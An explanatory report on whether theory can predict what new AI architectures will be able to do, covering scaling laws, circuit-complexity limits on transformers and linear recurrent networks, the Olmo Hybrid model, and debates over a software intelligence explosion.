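# Whether Theory Can Predict the Capabilities of New AI Architectures Before They Are Tested

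## Architectures, capabilities and the argument that designs must be tested

The architecture of an AI model is the number of layers of computation it has, what each layer does and how the layers connect. Engineers choose the architecture, train the model on data and then test it to find out what it can do. Machine learning researchers have long asked how much of the result can be worked out beforehand, and the question now matters in AI forecasting too. Some people doubt that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed, partly because they think nobody can calculate what a new design will do without building and testing it.

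### A model that follows a ball

Suppose a language model must predict the next word of this text: "The ball is under the left cup. Swap the left and middle cups. Swap the middle and right cups. The ball is now on the". The first swap moves the ball to the middle and the second moves it to the right, so the next word should be "right".

The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Before training, the weights are random, so the model gives a fitting word no higher probability than an unrelated one.

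Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For a single prediction, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that has learned only that the answer is one of three positions gives "right" a probability of 1/3, for a loss of about 1.10. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. A training program averages the loss over many texts, calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that average, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this a huge number of times. Training changes only the weights; engineers choose the architecture beforehand, along with hyperparameters such as layer width and step size.

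Language architectures differ most in how they handle earlier text. An attention layer scores every earlier token for relevance to the current one, then combines them, giving the most weight to those with the highest scores. At the end of the cup puzzle, it can still use the starting position and both swaps. The computation for each new token grows with the length of the text. The transformer, the architecture that has dominated language modelling since the early 2020s, is a stack of attention layers alternating with simpler ones.

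A recurrent layer keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it as each token arrives, without rereading earlier tokens. In the cups example, the memory would need to hold little more than the ball's current position. In a linear recurrent network, the layer can only multiply the old memory by a table of numbers and add something computed from the new token. This restriction makes the network much faster to train on long texts. A hybrid model mixes attention layers with recurrent ones.

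The cup puzzle is an example of state tracking, which means keeping a running state correct through a sequence of updates. A reader might guess that a recurrent design suits it better, since the task seems to require updating a memory. This report is about questions like whether anyone can do better than guess before training both models on a thousand swaps.

One more tool is necessary. When researchers train the same architecture at several sizes, the loss often falls along a regular curve, and they summarise the curve in a formula known as a scaling law:

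L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

C is the compute used in training, counted in arithmetic operations, and L(C) is the loss the model reaches with it. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no reader can always predict a writer's next word. A is a positive constant that scales the loss above E, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast that excess shrinks as compute grows. If α is 0.1, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the excess, and halving it takes 2^10, or roughly 1,000, times the compute. If α is 0.2, halving it takes only 2^5, or 32, times the compute. Researchers estimate E, A and α by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. A new architecture can change A, α or both, so a design that does worse than its rival in small runs can still do better in large ones.

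### What is predicted, and from what

The claim that theory cannot predict what a new architecture will do is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies what the prediction is about and what information the forecaster has.

A prediction may concern expressivity, meaning whether any choice of weights would make the architecture solve the cup puzzle for any number of swaps. Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks*, from 2019, described one such result, a theorem by Jesse Johnson. It shows that a network whose layers are no wider than the number of inputs cannot draw certain boundaries, however many layers it has. For example, if the inputs are the two coordinates of a point, the network needs at least three neurons per layer to draw a closed loop around a cluster of points.

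Predicting what training will find is a different problem, because training may never reach suitable weights even if they exist. The same article gives the standard example. In 1989, computer scientists proved that a network with a single layer can in principle perform any task if the layer can have unlimited neurons. But such networks are extremely hard to train, and the theorem has been of little use to anyone choosing a design.

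A model's loss is a single average over all kinds of text. Cup puzzles make up a tiny share of what people write, so two models could have almost the same loss even if only one of them could follow the ball. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel nevertheless called the loss on text held back from training an "extremely verifiable" basis for measuring progress in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, was more cautious in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in the newsletter Interconnects. He pointed out that people do not always find a model more productive when it is more accurate on paper, and that scaling laws predict a lower loss but not whether it will be worth anything.

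Finally, the prediction may be about capabilities, meaning tasks or classes of tasks that the trained model performs to a stated standard, such as following 100 swaps correctly 95 times in 100. Most people want to know about capabilities, and predictions of every other kind can be right even when the prediction about capabilities is wrong. Patel gives the example of the transformer, whose inventors wanted to beat the best existing systems at translation, but which also turned out to be very good at predicting text in general and at generating images. Someone who had perfectly forecast its translation scores in 2017 would have missed most of what made it important.

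Prediction is hardest when the forecaster has only the design, the data and the training rule. A first-principles prediction is a calculation of the trained model's behaviour from these, without training the model. It must use some shortcut, because carrying out every step of the training would be the same as training the model.

A forecaster may instead train small versions of the same design and extrapolate, for instance by fitting a scaling law to ten small runs and using it to predict the loss of a much larger one. This works without a theory of why the curve has that shape.

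The forecaster may instead rely on experience with similar designs. In 2019 Quanta Magazine reported two such rules of thumb, that convolutional networks (which repeat one pattern of connections across an image) suit pictures and that recurrent networks suit language. The second rule did not last, because transformers were already displacing recurrent networks in language work and took over within a few years.

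Combining four things to predict with three bases for predicting them gives twelve kinds of prediction. Someone can deny that theory can make one kind while accepting that it can make another. The most pessimistic claims about theory usually concern predicting capabilities from the design alone.

### The argument in four steps

People seldom state the whole argument at once. Written out, it runs:

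1. Current mathematics cannot derive a new architecture's capabilities.
2. So people, or AI systems, can learn those capabilities only by building the architecture and testing it.
3. So experiments limit the pace of progress.
4. So a system that redesigns itself cannot foresee the result, and neither can we.

The argument is directed against an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since design is one of those activities. It would build a better machine, which would build a better one still, in what Good called an intelligence explosion. Premises 2 and 3 challenge the assumption that design is purely intellectual. If designing an AI system involves running experiments, a cleverer designer still has to wait for the results and pay for the computers.

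The word "current" in premise 1 matters a great deal because the ignorance it describes may be temporary. Quanta Magazine contrasted the builders of skyscrapers, who know beforehand what load a tower will bear, with the builders of neural networks, who are "effectively building blind". Some practitioners have gone further and called the field alchemy. But Boris Hanin, a mathematician whom the magazine interviewed, compared the situation to steam engines before thermodynamics. Engineers built good trains without the theory and needed it only to get to rockets. Some researchers now say that a predictive theory of neural networks is emerging.

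The claim that no mathematics could ever predict a new architecture's capabilities is much stronger. It might be true if every correct calculation of the outcome of training took as many steps as the training itself, but Hanin's remarks don't support it. The difference matters for forecasting. If only today's mathematics is inadequate, premises 2 to 4 hold until somebody, possibly an AI system, finds better mathematics. If no mathematics could be adequate, those premises would apply to a superintelligence as much as to us.

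Premise 2 has a gap too, since it leaves open how large the test must be. Experiments remain necessary but hardly limit anything if a model that costs a few hundred dollars to train reveals what a far larger successor will do, whereas premise 3 becomes a serious problem if only the larger model reveals it. Much of the dispute among forecasters is about how large the test must be.

### Who argues this way, and what they conclude

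The recent debate is mostly about a *software* intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI progress through better algorithms, code and data while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the essay *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* in April 2025. In it, an imagined sceptic states premises 1 to 3 almost in full. The sceptic argues that machine learning is an empirical field and nobody can work out the answers in advance, so ever more AI researchers will have to wait for the same computers.

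The essay also gives an economist's version of the argument. If insight and experiments are complements, meaning that more of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other, then even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only by a limited factor, about 30 with one common choice of numbers. Forethought considers this one of the strongest objections but rejects its conclusion, arguing that a shortage of compute might not slow an explosion until its late stages.

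A paper with nearly the same title, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), attributes the same reasoning to sceptics, who argue that ideas must eventually be tested in experiments that use a lot of compute. Their opponents reply that better researchers would get more out of small experiments. The paper's own theoretical result is that an explosion requires both that research labour can substitute for compute and that AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

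Josephson (2025) defends the sceptical side in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago surveyed the language models published since about 2017 and ran some tests on a small model of 165 million parameters (weights). They sorted improvements into those that already help at small scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. The largest improvements, above all the transformer, went into the second group. Josephson concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is less likely than many suppose, and that restrictions on hardware would slow progress without stopping it. The argument is about small runs and does not address mathematics. In effect, Josephson completes premise 2 by adding that the tests must be large.

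Lambert comes closest to the everyday experience behind premise 1. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, written in 2025 against a forecast of explosive growth, Lambert described research as poking around in data, building up intuitions and launching big training runs on a hunch. For example, when Lambert helped to train the Tülu 3 family of open models, a small dataset meant to teach instruction following also improved mathematics and reasoning, which Lambert called "a lucky find". Lambert concluded that AI research would get faster but would not take off by itself within a few years. In the 2026 essay, Lambert granted that AI systems will come to choose hyperparameters and even architectures, but expected the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments, with progress looking more like a straight line than an exponential.

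Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, starts from something very like premise 1, that deep learning has come this far without much new theory, but treats it as a reason to expect a fast takeoff. In Patel's view, laboratories care whether a recipe works, not why, so the job suits AI systems that can tirelessly try one idea after another and check each against a measurable result. Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Lambert and Patel agree that the field advances by trial and error, but disagree about whether that process is slow when a machine does it.

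Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, leave that question open. They list at least four frictions, including the compute needed for experiments, diminishing returns, tasks that resist automation and processes that take a long time. They call the evidence mixed on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones, and ask for more data. They still find that there is a coherent path to an explosion that fits the existing evidence.

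Some people doubt an explosion without relying on premise 1. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of a software-only explosion within three years at 10 to 20%, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's first reason was that there is too little evidence for a feedback loop that keeps going long enough. Tim Dasey makes the general case for testing in *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps*, arguing that a new drug or material has to go through real trials however clever its designer is. But he exempts mathematics and computer science, where checking is quick, and thinks believers in takeoff are probably right about those fields. Architectures seem to be exempt too, unless testing them is as slow and costly as Josephson says.

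Premise 4 has fewer open advocates. Josephson and Lambert are concerned with pace and stop at premise 3. The older literature on self-improvement started from nearly the opposite view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Lambert quotes, defined a "seed AI" as one designed for self-understanding as well as self-modification. Premise 4 implies that this self-understanding would not enable the system to predict what its next design could do.

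*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) is mainly about how long each cycle of self-improvement takes. It shows that growth cannot shoot up to infinity, even in theory, unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. But Ord, a philosopher, also warns that self-improvement could make the jump from one released model to the next much larger, and so take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. That loss would matter if premise 2 is right, because watching those systems would be the only way to learn what such designs do.

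## What an architecture can compute in principle

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no choice of weights would let an architecture perform a given task. The architecture then cannot learn the task, whatever data it is trained on and however long. Premise 1 is already false for such tasks, because current mathematics can show before any training that a new design will lack an ability. How much these proofs help a forecaster depends on which tasks they cover and how closely trained models match them.

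### Why universal approximation predicts so little

The most famous theorem about expressivity dates from 1989 and concerns networks with one layer of neurons between input and output. It states that for any continuous function f on a bounded set of inputs and any error ε > 0, some network g of this kind satisfies |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every input x in the set. A similar theorem for transformers dates from 2020. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) summarizes it as showing that sufficiently large transformers can approximate any function from sequences to sequences.

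The universal approximation theorem starts with a function and an allowed error, and the network can then be as large as necessary. An engineer fixes the size first and wants to know which functions are possible. The theorem does not establish which functions a network with 4,096 neurons per layer can approximate. It also cannot help anyone choose between two designs if both can approximate everything when they are large enough.

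A lookup table shows how little the guarantee can mean in practice. A network could handle every string of 20 zeros and ones by storing an answer for each, which takes about a million entries. The theorem also holds for strings of 1,000 bits, but the table would then need about 10^301 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

More informative results come from fixing part of the design, usually the number of layers, and determining which tasks remain possible as the input grows.

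### Two classes of circuit

To study what an architecture can compute in principle, theorists compare neural networks with Boolean circuits. A circuit consists of gates wired together without loops, and each gate takes some zeros and ones and outputs a zero or a one. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If all the gates at one level work at the same time, depth measures how long the computation takes. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a task whose inputs vary in length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n.

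The class TC⁰ contains the tasks that constant-depth circuits of threshold gates can perform. A threshold gate can read any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least a certain number of them are 1. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is in TC⁰. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, four threshold gates each take the whole string as input. The first outputs 1 if there is at least one 1, the second if there are at least two, and so on, which gives 1, 1, 1, 0. A second level alternately adds and subtracts these outputs to get 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the count is odd. A string of 1,000 bits needs 1,000 gates in the first level, but the depth is still two levels.

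NC¹ circuits use gates with at most two inputs, and their depth can grow with the logarithm of n, so doubling the input length adds only a fixed number of levels. NC¹ contains everything in TC⁰, because a logarithmic-depth circuit of two-input gates can do the same counting as a threshold gate.

It also contains the task of following swaps. Instead of applying 1,000 swaps one by one, a circuit can combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, to get 500 rearrangements. Combining those in pairs gives 250, and after ten rounds only one rearrangement is left, because 2^10 is just over 1,000. With five or more objects, nobody knows how to do this with threshold gates in a number of rounds that stays constant as the list grows.

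### The transformer's limit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that any transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. Limited precision here means that the length of each number inside the model is proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) uses the same definition. Under it, a model given a million tokens has twice as many digits for each number as one given a thousand, which is enough to count the tokens or record a position among them.

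The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a shallow circuit of threshold gates. Scoring an earlier token for relevance takes a few multiplications of short numbers, and combining the tokens takes a sum of n numbers and a division. Threshold circuits can do all of this in constant depth. A 32-layer transformer then becomes a circuit 32 times as deep as the one for a single layer. Longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond practical levels, so computing with more digits would not remove the limit.

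In a state-tracking problem, the model is given a starting state x and a list of updates δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ, and must give the state after applying them all in order. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that when the updates are rearrangements of five or more objects, the problem is NC¹-complete, which means that any problem in NC¹ can be turned into this one by a very simple translation. If circuits in TC⁰ could follow five cups, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. So if the classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth can follow five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

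Five is the smallest number for which this holds. Rearrangements of three or four cups have a simpler algebraic structure, called solvable, and constant-depth threshold circuits can follow them. The three-cup ball puzzle is therefore within the limit, and adding two more cups puts it outside. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more natural examples of hard problems, such as computer code that repeatedly swaps the values of five variables, or chess games in certain notations. It also offers an intuition for the limit. Attention can look at every update at once, but it cannot combine them in a way that is fully sensitive to their order. Attention could apply one update per layer, but then the number of layers would have to grow with the text.

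All this depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, which is widely believed but seems to be unproved. In January, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) described the separation as a fundamental open problem. AI systems have since settled many old questions in complexity theory, but apparently not this one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-written results up to 7 October, has 40 entries in theoretical computer science, and none of them separates the two classes. Proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture, appeared in November, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judged that they supply no technique for separating traditional classes.

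Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ if they can read enough extra blank tokens after their input to give them more room to compute. An unconditional proof that these padded transformers cannot follow five cups would therefore separate TC⁰ from NC¹, which is why the assumption that the classes differ is hard to remove. If the classes turned out to be equal, padded transformers could follow the cups.

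A widely used conjecture is unlikely to turn out false, but it is possible. For more than two decades, researchers derived hardness results from the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any algorithm for certain logic puzzles must be. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false. Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the results derived from it could still be true, but they have lost that support.

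### What recurrent models can and cannot do

Recurrent models have a different weakness, which is that they cannot reliably recall every detail of an input too large for their memory. The proof needs no conjecture. Suppose a model's memory holds b bits. The model reads a list of m bits, is then given a position, and must report the bit at that position. There are 2^m possible lists but only 2^b memory states, so if m is larger than b, at least two lists must leave the memory in the same state. When the model is given a position where those lists differ, it returns the same answer for both, and one answer is wrong. The same problem arises when a model has to copy out a long text.

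Attention avoids this by keeping every earlier token, but this takes more memory. In Merrill and colleagues' comparison of single layers in a model with 7 billion parameters, a full attention layer needs 512 mebibytes once the text reaches 32,000 tokens, while the kind of recurrent layer they use needs 1.05 mebibytes at any length. Those 1.05 mebibytes hold nearly nine million bits, so the counting argument alone would allow the recurrent layer to recall long lists, but training is not guaranteed to produce a layer that uses its memory that efficiently. The same paper cites work suggesting that weaker recall accounts for most of the gap in loss between linear recurrent networks and transformers.

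Older recurrent networks suit the cup puzzle because they can hold the current state in memory and apply each update as it arrives, but the linear recurrent networks that researchers first proposed as rivals to the transformer do not. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) covers two of these linear networks, S4 and Mamba, which belong to a family called state-space models. Like transformers, they can compute only what is in TC⁰, so they cannot follow five cups if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

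This limit comes from how they update the memory. In Mamba, each number in the memory has its own multiplier, and the numbers never mix. These multiplications give the same result in any order, just as 3 × 5 equals 5 × 3. But the order of swaps matters. Doing the two swaps in the cup puzzle in the opposite order would leave the ball in the middle. The same 2024 paper proves that a small extension removes the limit, provided the table of multipliers mixes the numbers in memory and depends on the current token.

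### Parity and the missing minus sign

Some linear networks failed at an even easier task than following cups. For parity, the model only has to remember whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and one number in memory is enough. Start with s₀ = 1 and update it by the rule

s_t = s_(t−1) · (1 − 2x_t)

where x_t is the current bit. A 0 multiplies the state by 1 and leaves it alone, while a 1 multiplies it by −1 and flips its sign. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1:

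| Step t | Bit x_t | Multiplier 1 − 2x_t | State s_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The final state is −1, so the number of 1s is odd. The update is linear in the memory, so a linear recurrent network could carry it out, but Mamba cannot because its designers restricted the multipliers to the range from 0 to 1.

*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems, Zela and co-authors, 2024) proves that a linear recurrent network with finite precision and only positive eigenvalues cannot solve parity for strings of every length. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix, or table of numbers, scales a vector that stays on the same line. A negative eigenvalue also reverses the vector. When the memory is a single number, the eigenvalue is the multiplier.

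The proof, which *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) presents in simplified form, uses a string consisting only of 1s, so the correct answer alternates between odd and even at every step. Because every input is the same, every step applies the same multiplier, and if it is positive the state cannot alternate. With a multiplier of 0.5, for example, the state goes 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and in 16-bit arithmetic it rounds to zero after 25 steps. If the network also adds a constant at each step, the state settles at some other value, or grows until the available digits run out. In every case the state eventually stops changing, so it cannot keep track of the alternating answer.

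The title of the 2025 paper adds the condition that the two necessary properties must be unified, as they are in the rule above, where a single multiplier has both. A model might instead have one layer with multipliers that depend on the input but are never negative, and another with negative multipliers that are the same for every token. That model can handle the string of 1s, but it cannot solve parity in general.

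Negative eigenvalues also make swaps possible. DeltaNet is a linear recurrent network that multiplies its memory by the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 computed from the current token, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The eigenvalue along k is 1 − β, which is never negative. Suppose a ball is under one of two cups, and the memory (1, 0) means that it is under the first. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 1, the update turns (1, 0) into (½, ½), which no longer shows where the ball is. Grazzi and colleagues double β, so the eigenvalue can go down to −1. At that value, the update with the same k turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), which is a swap.

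They also proved that negative numbers alone are not enough for counting in threes, which requires tables with non-zero entries on both sides of the diagonal. A triangular table has non-zero entries on only one side. If its entries are ordinary numbers, its eigenvalues are the numbers on the diagonal, so it can flip a state back and forth but cannot send it round a cycle of three. A network that multiplies several DeltaNet-style tables at each step can recognise any regular language, which covers every task that needs only a fixed, finite number of states. Tracking the order of five cups is one such task, because they have only 120 arrangements.

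A hybrid of recurrent and attention layers can do more than either type of layer alone. Merrill and colleagues define a task called state-based recall, in which a program has a long list of bits and five variables that each point to a position in it. The program swaps the variables many times and then asks for the bit the first one points to. A recurrent network cannot store the list, and a transformer cannot track the swaps if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. A hybrid with DeltaNet-style layers can track the swaps in its recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention. It can also look up all five bits first and then swap those. With enough blank tokens, such hybrids can compute everything in NC¹, including evaluating any logical formula. Merrill and colleagues later trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid because of these results.

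### Writing out the steps

The limit on transformers applies to what the model computes between reading the text and producing one token. It does not apply when the model can write any amount of text before answering, which is called chain of thought. With five cups and 1,000 swaps, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. For each note, it only has to look up the previous position and the next swap, which attention does easily. Each note goes back in at the bottom layer, so 1,000 notes give the model 1,000 successive passes through its layers.

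*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* traces the strongest result to 2019, when Pérez, Marinković and Barceló showed that chain of thought makes transformers Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation if they can write for long enough. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), a 2023 proof showed that constant-size transformers can use written steps to solve arithmetic and dynamic programming problems that constant-depth transformers cannot solve without them. (Dynamic programming solves a large problem by combining stored solutions to smaller ones.) The content of the steps is essential, because transformers padded with blank tokens instead stay within TC⁰, however many tokens they get.

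Written steps take time because the model must produce them one after another. Still, products built on transformers could use them to trace a long program. This didn't contradict the 2022 theorem, because the products had changed how they used the architecture. A limit proved for an architecture applies to a system only if the system uses the architecture in the way the proof assumes.

### What models learn in practice

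Researchers test these results by training small models on artificial tasks. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) gives two reasons for using tasks such as adding numbers on a clock face or composing rearrangements of five objects: the experimenter can vary the number of states and the input length separately, and the model cannot rely on its knowledge of language or on memorised text.

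Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a linear recurrent network and a hybrid on three such tasks with increasingly long inputs. In the third task, the list of bits and the list of swaps grew together.

| Task | Transformer | Linear recurrent network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following swaps | Accuracy falls quickly | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Recalling one bit from a list | Perfect | Gets worse on long lists | Perfect |
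| State-based recall | Gets worse | Gets worse | Stays accurate |

All nine results agree with the theory. This is good evidence that the proofs describe something real about trained models, although the researchers designed the tasks to bring out exactly these differences.

The experiments on modified designs come closer to predicting what a new architecture will do. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* took S4, which in theory cannot follow five objects, and made its table of multipliers depend on the input, which in theory should be enough. The modified model learned to compose rearrangements with a single layer. Grazzi and colleagues made a smaller change, extending the range of the eigenvalues in Mamba and DeltaNet to include negative values. Both models then learned parity and improved consistently on other state-tracking tasks. The researchers also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter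 version on ordinary text to check that the change did not make training unstable, and it was competitive as a language model. Both papers published the proof and the test together, so neither put a forecast on the public record beforehand. But in each paper the reasoning went from the design to a specific new ability, and the modified models learned it.

The TC⁰ limit does not explain every transformer failure. Parity is in TC⁰, since two levels of threshold gates can compute it, so a padded transformer can express it. Yet Grazzi and colleagues report that current architectures, including transformers, cannot solve parity in a single pass.

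Parity is probably hard to learn because using most of the bits is no better than using none. A model that uses 999 bits of a random 1,000-bit string still has only an even chance of predicting the parity, so its loss is about 0.69, the same as if it had used none of them. Almost no small change to the weights lowers that loss, so training has little information about how to adjust them. Attention adds a further difficulty because it takes averages. Changing one bit in 1,000 shifts the average by only a thousandth, and the model must turn that shift into the opposite answer.

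Recurrent networks learn more easily when the task requires the running answer after every token, as in the experiments in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. The first answers are easy, and the rule that produces them also produces the later ones. But a trained network may only approximate the rule. If it learns a multiplier of −0.99 instead of −1, the state shrinks to about 0.00004 after 1,000 flips. The sign is still correct, but a small error elsewhere in the network could outweigh such a small value. Such a model would pass tests on short strings but fail on long ones.

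Theories of what models learn in training are less developed. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* observes that much of the literature deals with what transformers can express rather than what they can learn. One exception is a 2024 conjecture that transformers can begin to learn a function only if, roughly, the number of tokens that matter stays constant as the input gets longer. There are also some proofs, mostly for models with one or two layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* mentions one about selecting a few relevant tokens, which transformers provably learn and simpler networks without attention do not. It also describes a 2024 experiment in which small transformers learned to find paths through a graph. In each layer they tracked which points could be reached from a given point, and the distance covered grew exponentially with depth. So training sometimes finds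 the efficient method of combining steps in pairs. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves that a transformer rewarded only for correct final answers can learn to write out useful steps, but only with the right training data, so even this result is not a prediction from the architecture alone.

### From a theorem to a forecast

The limits in this section concern inputs of unlimited length, while users care about particular lengths. If the conjecture holds, no transformer of fixed depth can follow five cups through any number of swaps, but the theorem does not show whether a particular model will fail at 20 swaps or at 20 million. If each layer could do one round of combining swaps in pairs, 32 layers would be enough for about four billion swaps, more than any model reads at once. A transformer that fails after a few dozen swaps does so for some other reason, probably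 because training did not find the efficient method. The theorems also concern perfect accuracy, so they do not rule out a model that follows 100 swaps correctly in 95% of cases, which for many purposes counts as having the capability.

Real text is also less tidy than a list of swaps, and may leave the reader uncertain which swap took place. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) considers this case. A linear network can track known rearrangements of n objects with only n − 1 numbers in memory, or four for five cups. When the rearrangements are uncertain, it needs one number for every possible arrangement to keep a full record of the probabilities, or 120 for five cups and more than 3.6 million for ten.

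For some ordinary-looking tasks, theorists do not yet know whether the limit on transformers applies. The 2026 paper on knowledge tracing studies one such task, working out what a student has mastered when each concept depends on earlier ones. The answer depends on whether circuits in TC⁰ can solve this task in general, which is still an open question.

However, some of the proofs cover designs that do not exist yet. Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out that training very large models seems to require parallel computation, and that every architecture that allows this may face a similar trade-off between parallelism and expressive power. Merrill and colleagues made the point using another standard conjecture, that some problems with fast step-by-step solutions cannot be sped up much by working on many parts at once. If that is true, no architecture that processes long texts in parallel during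 training can express solutions to all the problems that an ordinary computer solves efficiently. This limit can be known for future architectures before anyone sees them, which is more than premise 1 allows.

The theoretical results are nearly all about what models will be unable to do. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), writes that we have no real idea why neural networks are as powerful as they are. An engineer cannot infer from a theorem about swaps whether a model that follows them will also write better code or answer more questions about history. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* proved that its extended design could track state and showed that it learned to do so, but left open whether such designs would be practical for large language models.

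## Whether greater expressive power makes a better model

In 2026, Merrill and colleagues tested the practical value of such designs at large scale. Most of them work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that had already published a transformer called Olmo 3 along with its data and training code. Their model, Olmo Hybrid, keeps as much as possible of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 but replaces three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones. Theory gave good reason to expect that such a model could learn to follow five cups, but much less reason to expect better exam answers or a lower loss on ordinary web pages.

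### The Gated DeltaNet layer

The recurrent layers are a variant of DeltaNet called Gated DeltaNet. Each layer runs 30 copies of the same operation side by side, and each copy has its own memory S, a table of 192 by 96 numbers. From every token the layer computes a key k of length 1, a value v, a query q, and two numbers α and β between 0 and 1. It then updates the memory and produces an output y:

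S_t = α_t · S_(t−1) · (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = S_t q_t

If α is close to 1 and β is ½, the bracketed term erases what the memory held under the key k, and the last term stores v there. A query equal to k then returns v. A smaller α makes the whole memory fade, which helps when old information no longer matters. The 2 in front of β is the change that allows negative eigenvalues, which make swaps possible.

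Olmo Hybrid has 32 layers in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Merrill and colleagues removed only the Olmo 3 attention layers that were limited to the latest 4,096 tokens, so the hybrid keeps all of Olmo 3's full-range attention.

### From the proof to small trained models

The central theorem is about state-based recall, the code puzzle that combines swaps with a lookup. In one hybrid that solves it, the recurrent layers track the position, and an attention layer then forms its query from that position.

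The proof assumes idealised attention only to the top-scoring tokens, and a model that answers without writing out intermediate steps. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) studies hybrids that do write out steps, and proves limits on the competing designs without relying on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

Merrill and colleagues' small test models, each with four layers, included versions without negative eigenvalues. At the hardest setting, with 128 swaps, 128 bits or both, the best run of each type scored as follows:

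| Task | Chance | Transformer | Recurrent | Hybrid | Hybrid without negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following swaps | 20% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Recalling one bit | 50% | 96% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| State-based recall | 50% | 54% | 64% | 100% | 57% |

The last column is the most informative, because a single change to the update rule removes the ability that theory predicts it will remove and leaves the other intact. The transformer's failure is harder to attribute to the theorem, because the theorem concerns unlimited lengths and the transformer was right only 28% of the time after just eight swaps.

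### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Both models have 7 billion parameters. The hybrid was trained on 5.50 trillion tokens and Olmo 3 on 5.93 trillion, according to Ai2's model card, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, with 35% fewer tokens. It matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 49% fewer. On six other benchmarks, it needed 19% to 58% fewer tokens to match Olmo 3.

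The benchmark scores were more mixed, at least until mid-training, a shorter phase on selected data that follows pretraining.

| Benchmark group | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
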